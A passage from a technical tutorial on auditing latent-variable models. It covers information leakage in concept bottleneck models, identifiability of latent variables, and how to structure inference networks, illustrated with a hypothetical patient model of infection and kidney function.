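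Other tests use accuracy. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures how far a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor given the true concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains simple classifiers on only the concepts that correlate most weakly with the label. If the classifiers do better with the predicted values of these concepts than with the true values, the predicted values must carry extra information.

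A low label-leakage score is reassuring only if the model uses its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, 0.098 and 0.108 for two designs with richer concept variables, and 0.002 for an energy-based design. The last score is so low because that design predicts the label directly from the image, bypassing its concepts. An auditor who recovered the graph first would have found the direct arrow from image to label.

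### What the experiments found

Concept accuracy is a poor guide to leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple 3D shapes that differed only in how heavily training weighted the concept labels. Both models predicted essentially all concepts and labels correctly. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the model trained with more weight on the concepts lost no label accuracy, while the other lost 67 percentage points. Across eight datasets and variants, the correlation between the label-leakage score and this drop in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

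They also looked for causes of leakage. Leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when concepts needed for the task were removed. It also rose in 7 of 9 comparisons when the final network was linear but the true relation between concepts and label was not. An auditor may like a linear final network because its coefficients are readable, but such a network can push the nonlinear part of the task into the concept variables, where it is hidden. The structured variational autoencoder had a similar problem with its emission network.

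Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that the label for "has wheels" no longer had anything to do with the picture, and retrained each model. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 1% for the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 image collection. A model with yes-or-no concepts scored 1.0%. A label-free model, which takes continuous concept scores from a separate image-and-text model, reached 65.3%, about the same as with the correct concepts, so its concept names had almost no effect on its accuracy.

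Corrections led to the same conclusion. As Park supplied the true values of 50 concepts, the yes-or-no model's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 64.0%, and the label-free model's fell from 64.8% to 61.2%.

### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Real concept sets are almost always incomplete, because nobody can list and annotate everything that matters for a task. A model that uses only the listed concepts will be inaccurate, and people will not use it. The paper calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for what the concepts lack and the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that a user changes when correcting that concept.

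To encourage this, he adds a training loss for the label error that remains after a user corrects every concept. He tested it on the bird data with only 22 concepts, using a model with 500 additional unnamed activations. The model identified 73.3% of species correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model restricted to the concepts, and predicted the concepts about equally well. For a typical species, 4.3 of its five largest weights were also among the five largest in the restricted model, compared with 4.5 between two training runs of the restricted model.

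The accuracy gain is large, and a restricted model with an incomplete concept set does not fully explain the species either. But the overlap in weights is weaker evidence than it looks. Five concepts with a weight of 2 can add at most 10 to a species' score, while 500 unnamed activations with a weight of 0.1 could add 50 if each were 1. So the unnamed activations could decide the result even if none of them has one of the largest weights.

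A few months later, Espinosa Zarlenga and others documented a problem with corrections. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when one of the two conditions holds exactly and the other holds as closely as we like.

Correcting a predicted grade can make the treatment recommendation wrong. Suppose the unnamed activations record only whether the right treatment is the usual one for the predicted grade. Even if the model predicts the wrong grade, the grade and the activations together still give the right treatment. If someone corrects the grade but leaves the activations unchanged, the recommendation becomes wrong because the activations still refer to the old grade.

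In their bird experiments, Verghese and colleagues corrected 50 concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the model at some point did worse than with no corrections. Adding a loss that penalises each harmful step reduced this to 51.4%. The harm was usually small, and accuracy hardly changed. But a busy clinician would correct two or three concepts and stop, and the model doesn't guarantee that so few corrections will help.

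Where the extra information goes matters to an auditor. If it sits in the decimals of a variable called "grade", the diagram is misleading and nobody can correct the grade safely. If the developers give it a separate, unnamed variable with its own arrow to the label, the auditor can hold that variable constant, measure how much accuracy the model loses, and report that the named concepts do not explain this part of the accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga's model has such a variable, so it is a better candidate for an audit than an equally accurate model with leaky concepts. The named concepts can leak even when there is a separate variable, so the auditor still has to test them.

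### Comparing the remedies

Discrete variables are the simplest defence against excess information, since a yes-or-no variable holds at most one bit. Rounding alone is not enough, because 22 yes-or-no concepts can hold 22 bits and naming one of 200 bird species takes only 7.6. Training the concept network without the species labels removes the incentive to use that capacity to encode the species.

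A model with discrete concepts can be nearly as accurate as one with continuous concepts when the concept set is good. In Park's tests on birds, the model with yes-or-no concepts was 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the continuous one. Park's own model adds a discrete latent class that links concepts which tend to occur together, so that correcting one also updates the others. It was 4.8 points more accurate than the continuous model. However, using discrete variables does not prevent collapse, as the two-cluster example shows.

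Adding noise to a concept variable hides the small differences in its value that carry leaked information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) adds Gaussian noise with variance 1 to every concept variable. It also penalises each variable's distribution for diverging from a target distribution that depends only on the true concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is centred at 3 if the concept is present and at −3 if it is absent. The table compares an ordinary model with one trained under the paper's strongest penalty. Leakage here is the share of the uncertainty about other task-relevant facts that the concept variables remove, beyond what the true concepts explain.

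| Data | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, penalised | Label accuracy, ordinary | Label accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

In the first two rows, the ordinary model's near-perfect accuracy came mostly from leakage. The penalty removed all of the leakage in those rows and barely lowered concept accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, it removed very little of the leakage.

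This penalty needs the true concept values, and the patient records do not include one for infection. The ordinary ELBO has a similar term, but that term pulls the infection variable towards a prior that does not depend on the patient's real condition. Increasing the term's weight therefore penalises useful and leaked information alike, and too large a weight causes collapse.

An injective emission network, in which different latent values always give different distributions of the data, helps prevent collapse. Wang and colleagues build such networks from invertible functions, so the networks are injective for any weights, and they prove that the posterior can then never equal the prior. In their experiments, this reduced collapse more than earlier methods did.

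The guarantee rules out only exact collapse. A temperature network that adds a thousandth of a degree per unit of infection is injective, but with measurement noise of 0.5 degrees and a standard Gaussian prior, each reading would provide only about 0.000003 bits of information about the infection. With a slope of 0.3 degrees per unit, it would provide 0.22 bits. Developers who want the infection variable to stay useful should set a minimum slope. Neither injectivity nor a minimum slope limits what other information the variable can carry, so they would also need the noise floor and the bounded mean described earlier.

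## Checking whether latent variables mean what their names say

The developers also claim that the variable called "infection" measures infection rather than something else that raises temperature. In the Pyro program, the name is only an address, `"I_2"`, and a Python variable, `I2`. Renaming both to "mood" throughout the code would not change any weight or forecast. Evidence that the variable measures infection therefore has to come from the graph's arrows, from assumptions about the patients, or from measurements of infection itself.

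### Rotating two latent variables

Take a simpler model with two independent standard normal latent variables, $z_1$ for infection and $z_2$ for kidney function. A single network $f$ uses both to compute the distribution of every measurement. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

$$z_1'=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2'=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

Each new variable has variance $(1+1)/2=1$, and their covariance is $(1-1)/2=0$. Both are Gaussian, so they are again independent standard normal variables. A new decoder can undo the rotation before it does anything else:

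$$f'(z_1',z_2')=f\!\left(\frac{z_1'-z_2'}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{z_1'+z_2'}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

The two models generate exactly the same distribution of charts, so no amount of data can distinguish them. But they describe patients differently. Someone with a severe infection and average kidney function, $(2,0)$ in the first model, becomes $(1.41,-1.41)$ in the second, which looks like a milder infection with poor kidney function.

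Training may still lead to one rotation over others. Many inference networks treat the latent variables as independent given the chart, and this approximation is better for some rotations than for others, so the ELBO can differ even when the likelihood does not. This difference comes from the inference network and is not evidence about the patients.

### What a sparser graph rules out

The patient model's graph does not allow this rotation. After the rotation, temperature would depend on $z_1'-z_2'$, so it would need arrows from both latent variables, but the graph has an arrow to temperature only from infection.

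The argument also covers other mixtures. Suppose the developers retrain the model, and each patient's new pair $(I',K')$ is an invertible function of the old pair $(I,K)$. Given the patient's state, the temperature has the same distribution in both versions. That distribution depends only on $I$ in the old version and only on $I'$ in the new one. If different infection values always give different temperature distributions, then $I'$ is an invertible function of $I$ alone.

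An auditor should check that last condition by plotting the temperature network's output against severity. If the curve is flat above some severity, the infection variable can encode other information in that range without changing the temperature, which is one way leakage can arise. Two models can also fit equally well without being related by an invertible function of the pair, as the example of the dose hidden in the decimals showed.

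Even when the argument holds, the graph doesn't determine the direction of the scale, since we can replace $I$ by $-I$ and adjust the networks to match. If the prior and the transitions can take any shape, we can also replace $I$ by $I^3$ or any other invertible function of it. A fixed standard normal prior on the first day removes most of this freedom, because $I$ and $-I$ are the only continuous invertible functions of $I$ that preserve it. But the scale is then a convention, so if real severity is skewed, with a few very ill patients, equal steps in the learned variable are not equal steps in severity.

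Latent variables are identifiable up to a class of transformations if, whenever two models satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data distribution, their latent variables differ only by a transformation in that class. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) lists three standard classes. The table shows versions of them applied to the patient model, along with a fourth, weaker class.

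| Ambiguity class | What a retrained model may do | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation, scaling and shift | Swap the variables, reverse them, change their units and zero points | "This patient improved twice as much as that one" |
| Elementwise | Also stretch each variable unevenly | The order of patients, up to reversal |
| Affine | Replace each variable by a weighted sum of both, plus a constant | The eigenvalues of a linear transition |
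| Block-wise | Replace the pair by any invertible function of it | Only statements about the pair as a whole |

A statement about infection alone needs one of the first two classes.

### Independent latent variables without further assumptions

Non-Gaussian priors have the same problem. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for any two or more independent latent variables with a density, infinitely many invertible transformations preserve the joint distribution while making every new variable depend on every old one. One such transformation converts each variable to a standard normal by matching percentiles, rotates the results, and converts back.

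Their theorem is close to an older result about nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent sources from an unknown nonlinear mixture. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that the data do not, in general, determine the sources. Mistakes are still easy to make in this area, and *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (2022) gives a counterexample to a later published theorem on recovering latent factors without supervision.

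Locatello and colleagues also tested whether methods meant to give each latent variable one meaning work better in practice than theory suggests. They trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders on seven image collections, using six such methods, six settings per method and 50 random seeds per setting. The seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not tell good models from bad ones without the true factors. Most methods made random draws of the latent variables uncorrelated, but the inference network's means, which are the values people usually read, often remained correlated.

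*Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) proves that when the latent distribution is left open, the data fail to determine the parameters exactly for almost every parameter value. A change in the latent distribution can cancel any sufficiently small change in the parameters, even if the distribution's mean, variance or any finite list of moments is fixed. The number of latent variables can also be ambiguous.

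Restricting the decoder can reduce the ambiguity in what the latent variables represent. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) imposes an orthogonality condition on the decoder, which determines the latent variables up to one fixed rotation. If at most one latent variable is Gaussian, the rotation is also determined, and only an elementwise ambiguity remains. A standard variational autoencoder does not meet the second condition because all its latent variables are Gaussian.

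### Using context and time

Observing a variable that changes the latent distribution can also rule out the rotation. Suppose infection and kidney function both have variance 1 in ward A, but infection has variance 4 in ward B, which takes more varied cases. The rotated variables are still independent in ward A, but in ward B their covariance is $(1-4)/2=-1.5$, a correlation of −0.6. A model that requires independence within each ward rules out the rotated version. If both variances were 4 in ward B, the covariance would be zero again and the second ward would not help.

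The ward is an auxiliary variable. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) reviews theorems of this kind, in which auxiliary information or the order of a time series makes nonlinear component analysis possible. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent Representation for Multivariate Time Series with Structural Dynamics* (Chang and Kim, 2026) uses both. In its model, context such as the calendar date changes the distribution of the random shocks that drive each latent variable, and each variable responds only to its own shocks and its own past. With $r$ latent variables and shocks from a Laplace distribution, the context must take at least $r+1$ values that change the shocks in sufficiently different ways. The latent variables are then identified up to permutation, scaling and shift.

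The proof fails if the shocks are Gaussian or if the latent variables influence one another. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the patient model, which has an arrow from infection to kidney function. The context also must not be computed from the measurements, so a ward assignment based on the patient's temperature would not qualify.

Chang and Kim tested how well their model recovers latent variables, using simulated data with 20 measured series, 200 time steps and five latent variables. They scored it with the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, which matches each learned variable to a true one and averages the absolute correlations. Their model scored 0.65 and an ordinary variational autoencoder 0.61, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.06 across simulations. On data without dynamics, their model did worse than the autoencoder, 0.57 against 0.64. The guarantee applies to the best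 possible fit with unlimited data, and it made little difference at this sample size.

Time can sometimes do the work of a context variable, because yesterday's state changes the distribution of today's. However, this breaks down for a very common choice of noise. Write the transition as $z_t=g(z_{t-1})+\varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is Gaussian with the same variance in every direction and on every day. For any rotation $R$, the rotated state $z_t'=Rz_t$ follows

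$$z_t'=R\,g(R^{-1}z_{t-1}')+R\varepsilon_t.$$

The rotated noise has the same distribution as before, and a flexible network can represent the new transition as easily as the old one. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about additive Gaussian noise of constant variance, which it calls the standard assumption. The paper proves that the ambiguity is at most affine if the emission is one-to-one and the dynamics are not degenerate, but it does not narrow the ambiguity further using temporal structure alone. In the patient model, the variance can depend on the state, and the missing arrow from kidney function to infection rules out many rotated transitions.

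Some models have several layers of latent variables, such as a slow illness that drives a faster infection. *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (Li, Fu et al., 2025) proves that $L$ layers require $2L+1$ consecutive observations, so one layer needs three days and two layers need five. The past, present and future measurements are independent given the current latent state, so they act as three separate views of it. The first theorem identifies the latent variables only block-wise, which means that variables within a block may still be mixed together. They can be identified individually, up to an invertible transformation of each, if the links between layers are also sparse and the past changes the latent distribution in enough different ways. The paper tests recovery of the latent variables in simulations, but its eleven benchmarks measure only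 the quality and controllability of generated time series.

### Switching between regimes

In the ward example the auditor knows which patient was in which ward. Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems*, show that regimes nobody observes can serve the same purpose. Their model resembles the switching autoencoder, but its transitions can be nonlinear and the latent state can influence the next switch. They establish three results:

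1. The data determine the continuous latent state up to an affine transformation.
2. Once we fix the latent coordinates, the data determine each regime's dynamics and the switching probabilities, up to renumbering the regimes.
3. If the noise variances change between regimes in a different proportion for each latent variable, only order, scale and zero point remain open.

The ward example illustrates the last condition. A resistant phase helps to separate infection from kidney function if the noise in infection doubles while the noise in kidney function stays the same, but not if both double.

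The first result requires strong assumptions. Each regime must be likely to continue, at least in some region of states, and the regimes must produce clearly different movements for long enough to tell them apart. The measurements must also exactly determine both the latent state and the measurement noise. An auditor can tell by counting that the patient model violates this last assumption, because two measurements a day cannot determine both the two latent variables and the noise.

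The main test used 10,000 short videos of a ball bouncing inside a box in one of four directions. The table gives the F1 score (1 is perfect) for the inferred direction, first on frames the model received and then on its own forecasts.

| Model | Identifiability theorem | Arrow from position to next direction | Given frames | Forecast frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΩSDS, recurrent (the new method) | yes | yes | 1.000 | 0.932 |
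| SNLDS | no | yes | 0.998 | 0.913 |
| ΩSDS, non-recurrent | yes | no | 0.867 | 0.362 |
| iSDS | yes | no | 0.819 | 0.345 |

The ball changes direction when it reaches a wall, so the model needs an arrow from position to direction. The model with this arrow but no identifiability theorem did almost as well as the best one. Both models that had a theorem but lacked the arrow forecast badly, so a theorem is little use when the graph is wrong.

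### Intervening on latent variables

Experiments can separate latent variables that passive observation leaves mixed. Tolle and colleagues consider hard interventions, which set a latent variable from outside and remove its dependence on the past. If we could set tomorrow's infection regardless of today's state, infection would no longer depend on the past. Any mixture of infection and kidney function would still depend on it through kidney function, so the complete loss of dependence distinguishes the unmixed variable.

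The theorem requires Gaussian transitions, a one-to-one emission, and latent states that can reach every value both with and without interventions. For every pair of latent variables, at least one intervention must affect exactly one of them. Under these conditions, the latent variables are identified up to permutation, scaling and shift. The model learns from the data which latent variable an intervention affects, so this doesn't have to be known in advance.

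The antibiotic dose meets the condition on pairs, since it acts on infection and not directly on kidney function. But it is not a hard intervention, because tomorrow's infection still depends on today's. A drug that completely cleared the infection, however severe, would be much closer to one. When Tolle and colleagues made the interventions softer in simulations, recovery of the latent variables still partly worked, but the theorem does not cover soft interventions.

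In a simulated system with two stable states, the match between the true and learned latent paths rose from near chance without interventions to nearly perfect with about 600. Varying the strength of the interventions and spacing them irregularly also helped, which is an argument for the random doses in the patient trial. The correlation between reconstructed and real measurements stayed near its maximum even when the latent variables were wrong. The accuracy of forecasts made from the first state alone closely tracked how well the model recovered the latent variables, so it is a better warning sign when the true latent values are unknown.

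In recordings from one macaque and one person with epilepsy, only predictions could be tested. At a stimulation site absent from the training data but 3.5 mm from one that was included, the nonlinear model's predictions correlated at 0.71 with the recorded response, compared with 0.37 for a linear model. Good predictions at that site support the model, but they do not show what any latent variable represents.

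### Grouping the measurements

The patient graph assigns each measurement to one latent variable, and several theorems use structure of this kind. *Causal Representation Learning Made Identifiable by Grouping of Observational Variables* (2023) divides the measurements into groups that do not share latent variables, and restricts how latent variables in different groups can influence one another. *Identifiable Bayesian Deep Generative Copulas with Unknown Layer Widths* (2026) covers yes-or-no latent variables. Its proof uses at least two measurements that belong to each latent variable alone, along with a condition on the other measurements. The only ambiguity left is relabelling. The patient model has one measurement per latent variable each day, although the sequence of days provides more evidence.

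Weaker conclusions are still possible when groups overlap. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) proves results about sets of latent variables, assuming that the learned model has no more links between latent and observed variables than the real process does.

*Where Latents Belong and How They Flow* (Li, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) shows how to determine a latent variable's place in the graph, meaning which groups of measurements it affects, whether the past influences it, and whether it influences the future. Earlier methods could find each of these separately but might match them to different latent variables. The new theorem matches all three to the same latent variable. It assumes that there is enough variation within each group and in the transitions, and again that the learned model has no more links than the real one. Li, Zhang and Zheng tested recovery on synthetic data and applied the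 method to recordings of meetings, where the groups are the participants.

This suggests that an auditor could test the developers' diagram by training a version of the patient model that allows every arrow but penalises each one it uses. If the trained model uses one latent variable for temperature and another for creatinine, the data support the division. If it uses a single variable for both, the two names are in doubt, even if the original code separates them cleanly.

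### Which assumptions an auditor can verify

An identifiability theorem compares models that all satisfy its assumptions. For the learned infection variable to match the real one, the process that generated the patients' data must satisfy them too. This is much harder to establish than that the model satisfies them.

| Assumption | Check in the model | Check in the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Each latent variable affects only its own measurements | Read the code | Medical knowledge; the records test only some consequences |
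| The context or dose does not depend on the patient | Read the code | Trial protocol |
| Different latent values give different measurements | Count dimensions and plot the emission | Requires a direct measure of infection |
| Noise levels change differently across regimes | Compute them from the networks | Requires a direct measure of infection |
| An intervention affects one latent variable only | Read the code | Pharmacology or a separate experiment |

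Checking the noise levels only in the trained model would be circular, since they describe the latent variables whose meaning is in question. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues applied their method to dance videos with no record of the true regimes. They write that for such data, "assumption verification is a fundamental limitation of identifiability theory".

If the assumed structure is slightly wrong, recovery of the latent variables may be only slightly worse. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) studies recovery when the assumed structure is wrong and obtains approximate results for groups of latent variables. Justifying a name like "infection" would require approximate results for individual variables, which remain future work.

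### Anchoring a variable with labels

A more direct approach is to measure the named quantity for some patients. If the hospital takes a daily bacterial count from a tenth of them, the developers can treat infection as observed for those patients and as latent for everyone else. These measurements tie the variable to the count and fix its direction and scale.

Siddharth, Paige and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disentangled Representations with Semi-Supervised Deep Generative Models*, built a general method for this. Unlabelled examples contribute the usual ELBO. For labelled examples, the method uses the known value in place of a draw from the inference network, and adds a term that rewards the inference network for predicting the label. Their first model explains an image of a handwritten digit by two latent variables, the digit and the writing style, and only the digit has labels. With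 50,000 images, the error in the inferred digit fell as they added labels:

| Labelled images | Error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.7% |
| 600 | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.9% |
| 3,000 | 1.6% |

On photographs of house numbers, the error was still 39% when 1,000 of the 70,000 images were labeled. So enough labels for one kind of data can be far too few for another.

Labels can also make one variable match its name well and another badly in the same model. Siddharth and colleagues trained a model on photographs of 38 people, with identity and lighting direction labelled in six images per person. The error was 3.5% for identity and 17.6% for lighting, compared with 1.9% and 3.1% when every image was labelled. An auditor should therefore measure the error separately for each named variable, on labelled patients the developers did not use in training. Known rules about how a concept changes over time can act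 as a weaker kind of label.

### Anchoring a variable with indicators

Many useful quantities can't be measured directly. Psychologists have long estimated hidden traits from sets of indicators, such as survey questions chosen to reflect motivation. *Structural Equation–VAE* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks. Each latent variable has its own group of indicators and its own decoder. Another latent variable feeds into every group to absorb influences they share, such as a respondent's tendency to agree with everything.

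The model recovered the hidden factors better than six other autoencoders on simulated tables with up to 50,000 rows, 4 to 12 factors and six indicators per factor. With 30,000 rows or more, its scores for separating the factors exceeded 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. In tests that switched individual training penalties on and off, a penalty on dependence among the latent variables raised their average correlation with the true factors by 0.10 at 5,000 rows and 0.04 at 50,000. The other changes made a difference of less than 0.03.

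Zhang and colleagues conclude that the grouping, rather than the penalties, accounts for the model's performance. This is plausible, but they did not test the same model without the grouping, so their evidence is the comparison with other autoencoders. The simulation used the grouping that the model assumed, except that 15% of the indicators also depended on a second factor. It therefore does not show what happens when a researcher assigns an indicator to the wrong group.

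The shared latent variable also weakens the graph's guarantee. Suppose we flip the sign of the infection variable whenever the shared variable is positive. The infection variable is still standard normal and independent of the shared variable, and a decoder that takes both as inputs can undo the flip. The model fits the data equally well, but a high value now means severe infection for some patients and mild infection for others.

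A different problem remains even when we know every parameter of the model. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, calls it factor indeterminacy and traces the debate about it back to the 1920s. In the earlier fever example, severity has variance 1 and the thermometer adds noise of variance 1. The best estimate $\hat z$ then explains half the variance of the true severity, so

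$$z=\hat z+u,$$

where $u$ is independent of the reading and has variance 0.5. Now define $z'=\hat z-u$. It has the same relation to the reading as $z$ does, so it satisfies the model equally well. Yet the correlation between $z$ and $z'$ is $0.5-0.5=0$. Two unrelated quantities could both be "the infection" in this model.

More indicators shrink the gap. With six indicators as accurate as the thermometer, the estimate explains 6/7 of the variance, and the correlation between $z$ and $z'$ is $6/7-1/7=0.71$. Peeters shows that the problem disappears as the number of indicators grows without limit. A model with one or two indicators per latent variable may therefore describe the population correctly but give scores that mean little for an individual patient.

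### Retraining and comparing

An auditor with no labels can at least find out whether a variable comes out the same each time:

1. Train the model about ten times with different random seeds, keeping the data and the code the same.
2. Run each version on the same patients, preferably ones with long charts, whose latent states are less uncertain.
3. For every pair of versions, compare the latent variables after allowing for the transformations that the graph and the assumptions leave open. If stretching is allowed, use rank correlation, which compares only the order of the patients, and ignore its sign.
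4. Predict infection in one version from infection in the other, using a flexible regression. Then add kidney function as a second predictor. If the prediction improves clearly, at least one version has mixed the two.
5. Repeat the comparison with the patients shuffled in one version, to see what score chance alone would give.

If a model's latent variables have no names, the auditor must first match them across versions. *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (2026) does this on 5,000 data points for the 45 pairs of versions from ten seeds, and also compares the arrows each version learned among its latent variables. *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (2026) compares runs with each other and, on simulated systems such as pendulums, with the truth. In the patient model, the graph already determines which variables correspond, so if infection in one version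 resembles kidney function in another, the auditor has found a fault.

The regression in step 4 is necessary because mixed variables can still correlate highly with the originals. Suppose a second version's infection variable is two parts infection and one part kidney function, and its kidney variable is the reverse. If the original variables are independent, the matched correlations are 0.89. If the originals have a correlation of 0.8, which is possible when infections damage kidneys, the matched correlations rise to 0.98, although the mixing is just as bad. In tests by Joshi and colleagues, the MCC reached 0.97 for mixed variables when the true ones were strongly correlated. They also found that the MCC rises for random variables when there are many of them and few data points.

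Disagreement between versions is strong evidence against a name, since the same word can't be right for several different quantities. Agreement is much weaker evidence for the name, because all ten versions share the same records, graph and network design and can make the same mistake. *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* describes its scores as measures of reproducibility, not accuracy. In the patient model, "infection" is whatever raises the temperature, responds to the antibiotic and affects the kidneys a day later. If most fevers in the trial came from inflammation after surgery, the variable could represent inflammation in every version.

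To support the name "infection", the auditor needs evidence from outside the training data. Bacterial counts from a few dozen patients would show whether the variable follows infection, and data from heatstroke patients would show whether it stays low when a patient has a fever without an infection. The auditor can also check how the variable responds to paracetamol, which lowers a fever without killing bacteria. If the estimated infection drops after each tablet, the variable is tracking fever, even if ten versions of the model agree on the estimate.

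## Checking the inference network separately from the model

Finally, the developers claim that the inference network's estimate for a new patient is close to the model's posterior. A doctor who uses the model sees this estimate because the exact posterior takes too long to compute. The inference network (the guide, in Pyro) has its own weights and graph, so it can give the doctor wrong answers even when the model is right.

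### Why reversing the arrows is not enough

The model's arrows run from causes to measurements and inference runs the other way, so it is tempting to design the inference network by reversing every arrow. Suppose a bacterial infection $A$ and a viral infection $B$ occur independently, each with probability 0.1, and a fever $F$ appears whenever at least one is present. A fever then has probability $1-0.9^2=0.19$. Among patients with a fever, the probabilities are:

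| | $B$ absent | $B$ present |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ absent | 0 | 0.474 |
| $A$ present | 0.474 | 0.053 |

Each infection now has probability 0.526, and the two are strongly dependent. If a test finds $A$, the probability of $B$ falls back to 0.1, because $A$ already accounts for the fever. If the test rules out $A$, $B$ is certain. Statisticians call this explaining away, and it happens because $F$ is a collider.

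Reversing the arrows turns the collider into the fork $A\leftarrow F\to B$, which makes $A$ and $B$ independent given the fever. A network with this graph can get both probabilities of 0.526 right, but it then assigns probability $0.474^2=0.22$ to the impossible case where the patient has neither infection.

Training on the ELBO leads to a different error. The divergence from $q$ to the true posterior is infinite if $q$ gives any probability to an impossible case, so an independent $q$ has to make one of the infections certain. The best probability for the other is then 0.1. The network's output is therefore that the patient definitely has $A$ and probably not $B$, or the reverse. Both solutions have the same ELBO, and each has a divergence of 0.64 nats from the true posterior. Adding an arrow from $A$ to $B$ in the inference network removes the error, because the network can then draw $A$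 with probability 0.526 and draw $B$ conditional on the result.

The patient model has the same pattern in $K_1\to K_2\leftarrow I_1$. High creatinine on day two can mean that the kidneys were already weak on day one or that the infection was severe, so evidence for one explanation makes the other less likely.

### Building a faithful inverse graph

Webb, Goliński and colleagues (2018), in *Faithful Inversion of Generative Models for Effective Amortized Inference*, give an algorithm that finds the arrows an inference network needs. Its output is faithful, meaning that it asserts no independence that the model's graph lacks. It is also minimal, meaning that removing any one arrow would make it unfaithful. The algorithm imitates variable elimination, a classical method that computes probabilities by summing out one variable at a time:

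1. Ignore the directions of the model's arrows, and connect any two variables that share a child.
2. Choose a latent variable to eliminate from those whose latent children are all gone. If there are several, take the one that needs the fewest new connections in step 3.
3. Make its remaining neighbours its parents in the inverse graph, and connect those neighbours to one another.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no latent variables remain.

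For the first two days of the patient model, step 1 connects $I_1$ to $D_1$ because both are parents of $I_2$, and connects $I_1$ to $K_1$ because both are parents of $K_2$. The elimination then goes as follows.

| Eliminated | Parents in the inverse graph | New connections |
|---|---|---|
| $I_2$ | $I_1, D_1, T_2$ | $T_2$ to $I_1$ and $D_1$ |
| $K_2$ | $I_1, K_1, C_2$ | $C_2$ to $I_1$ and $K_1$ |
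| $K_1$ | $I_1, C_1, C_2$ | $C_1$ to $I_1$ and $C_2$ |
| $I_1$ | $D_1, T_1, C_1, T_2, C_2$ | only among the observed variables |

In the third row, the algorithm chooses $K_1$ over $I_1$ because it needs two new connections instead of eight. Reading the table from the bottom up gives the structure of the inference network:

$$q(I_1\mid D_1,T_1,C_1,T_2,C_2)\;q(K_1\mid I_1,C_1,C_2)\;q(K_2\mid I_1,K_1,C_2)\;q(I_2\mid I_1,D_1,T_2).$$

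This graph has 14 arrows into the latent variables. The algorithm can also eliminate parents before children, which gives 18 arrows here, so both orders are worth trying. Connecting everything would take 26 arrows. If we only reversed the model's arrows, the network would estimate $K_2$ from $C_2$ alone, without using the previous day's creatinine. An older heuristic also connects the parents of each shared child, but it would still leave out the previous day's creatinine.

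Webb and colleagues tested the algorithm on tree-shaped Gaussian models in which only the leaves are observed and the exact posterior is known. They gave every inference network about 160,000 parameters. Only the networks with faithful graphs could recover the posterior, and those with fewer arrows learned faster. A network with a somewhat larger faithful graph ended up slightly more accurate than the one with the most compact graph, possibly because its design was different. When they added 12 or 16 needless arrows to a faithful graph, the network learned more slowly and ended up less accurate.

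In another experiment, a variational autoencoder with 30 latent variables was trained on handwritten digits, using inference networks of ten sizes. The faithful network did better at every size than one that treated the latent variables as independent. As the networks grew, the gap between the ELBO and the log-probability of the data shrank for the faithful network and widened for the independent one.

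Software can now derive this structure from the model. Weilbach's *Structured amortized variational inference* describes a compiler that turns a model's specification into a faithful inverse graph and uses it to constrain a neural network. *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* (Habermann, Radev and colleagues, 2026) does this for models with groups, such as patients within hospitals. The method adds latent variables one at a time and uses d-separation to find the smallest set of inputs each one needs. Even a simple two-level model has five valid inverse factorizations, and only two allow the same network to handle every group separately.

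### Which measurements each state needs

For a state-space model, d-separation gives the answer for a sequence of any length. The chain rule splits the posterior into one factor per day, $p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},x_{1:N})$. Every path from an earlier measurement to $z_t$ passes through $z_{t-1}$, which blocks it. The measurements from day $t$ onwards are downstream of $z_t$, so nothing blocks them. Krishnan and colleagues therefore write the posterior as

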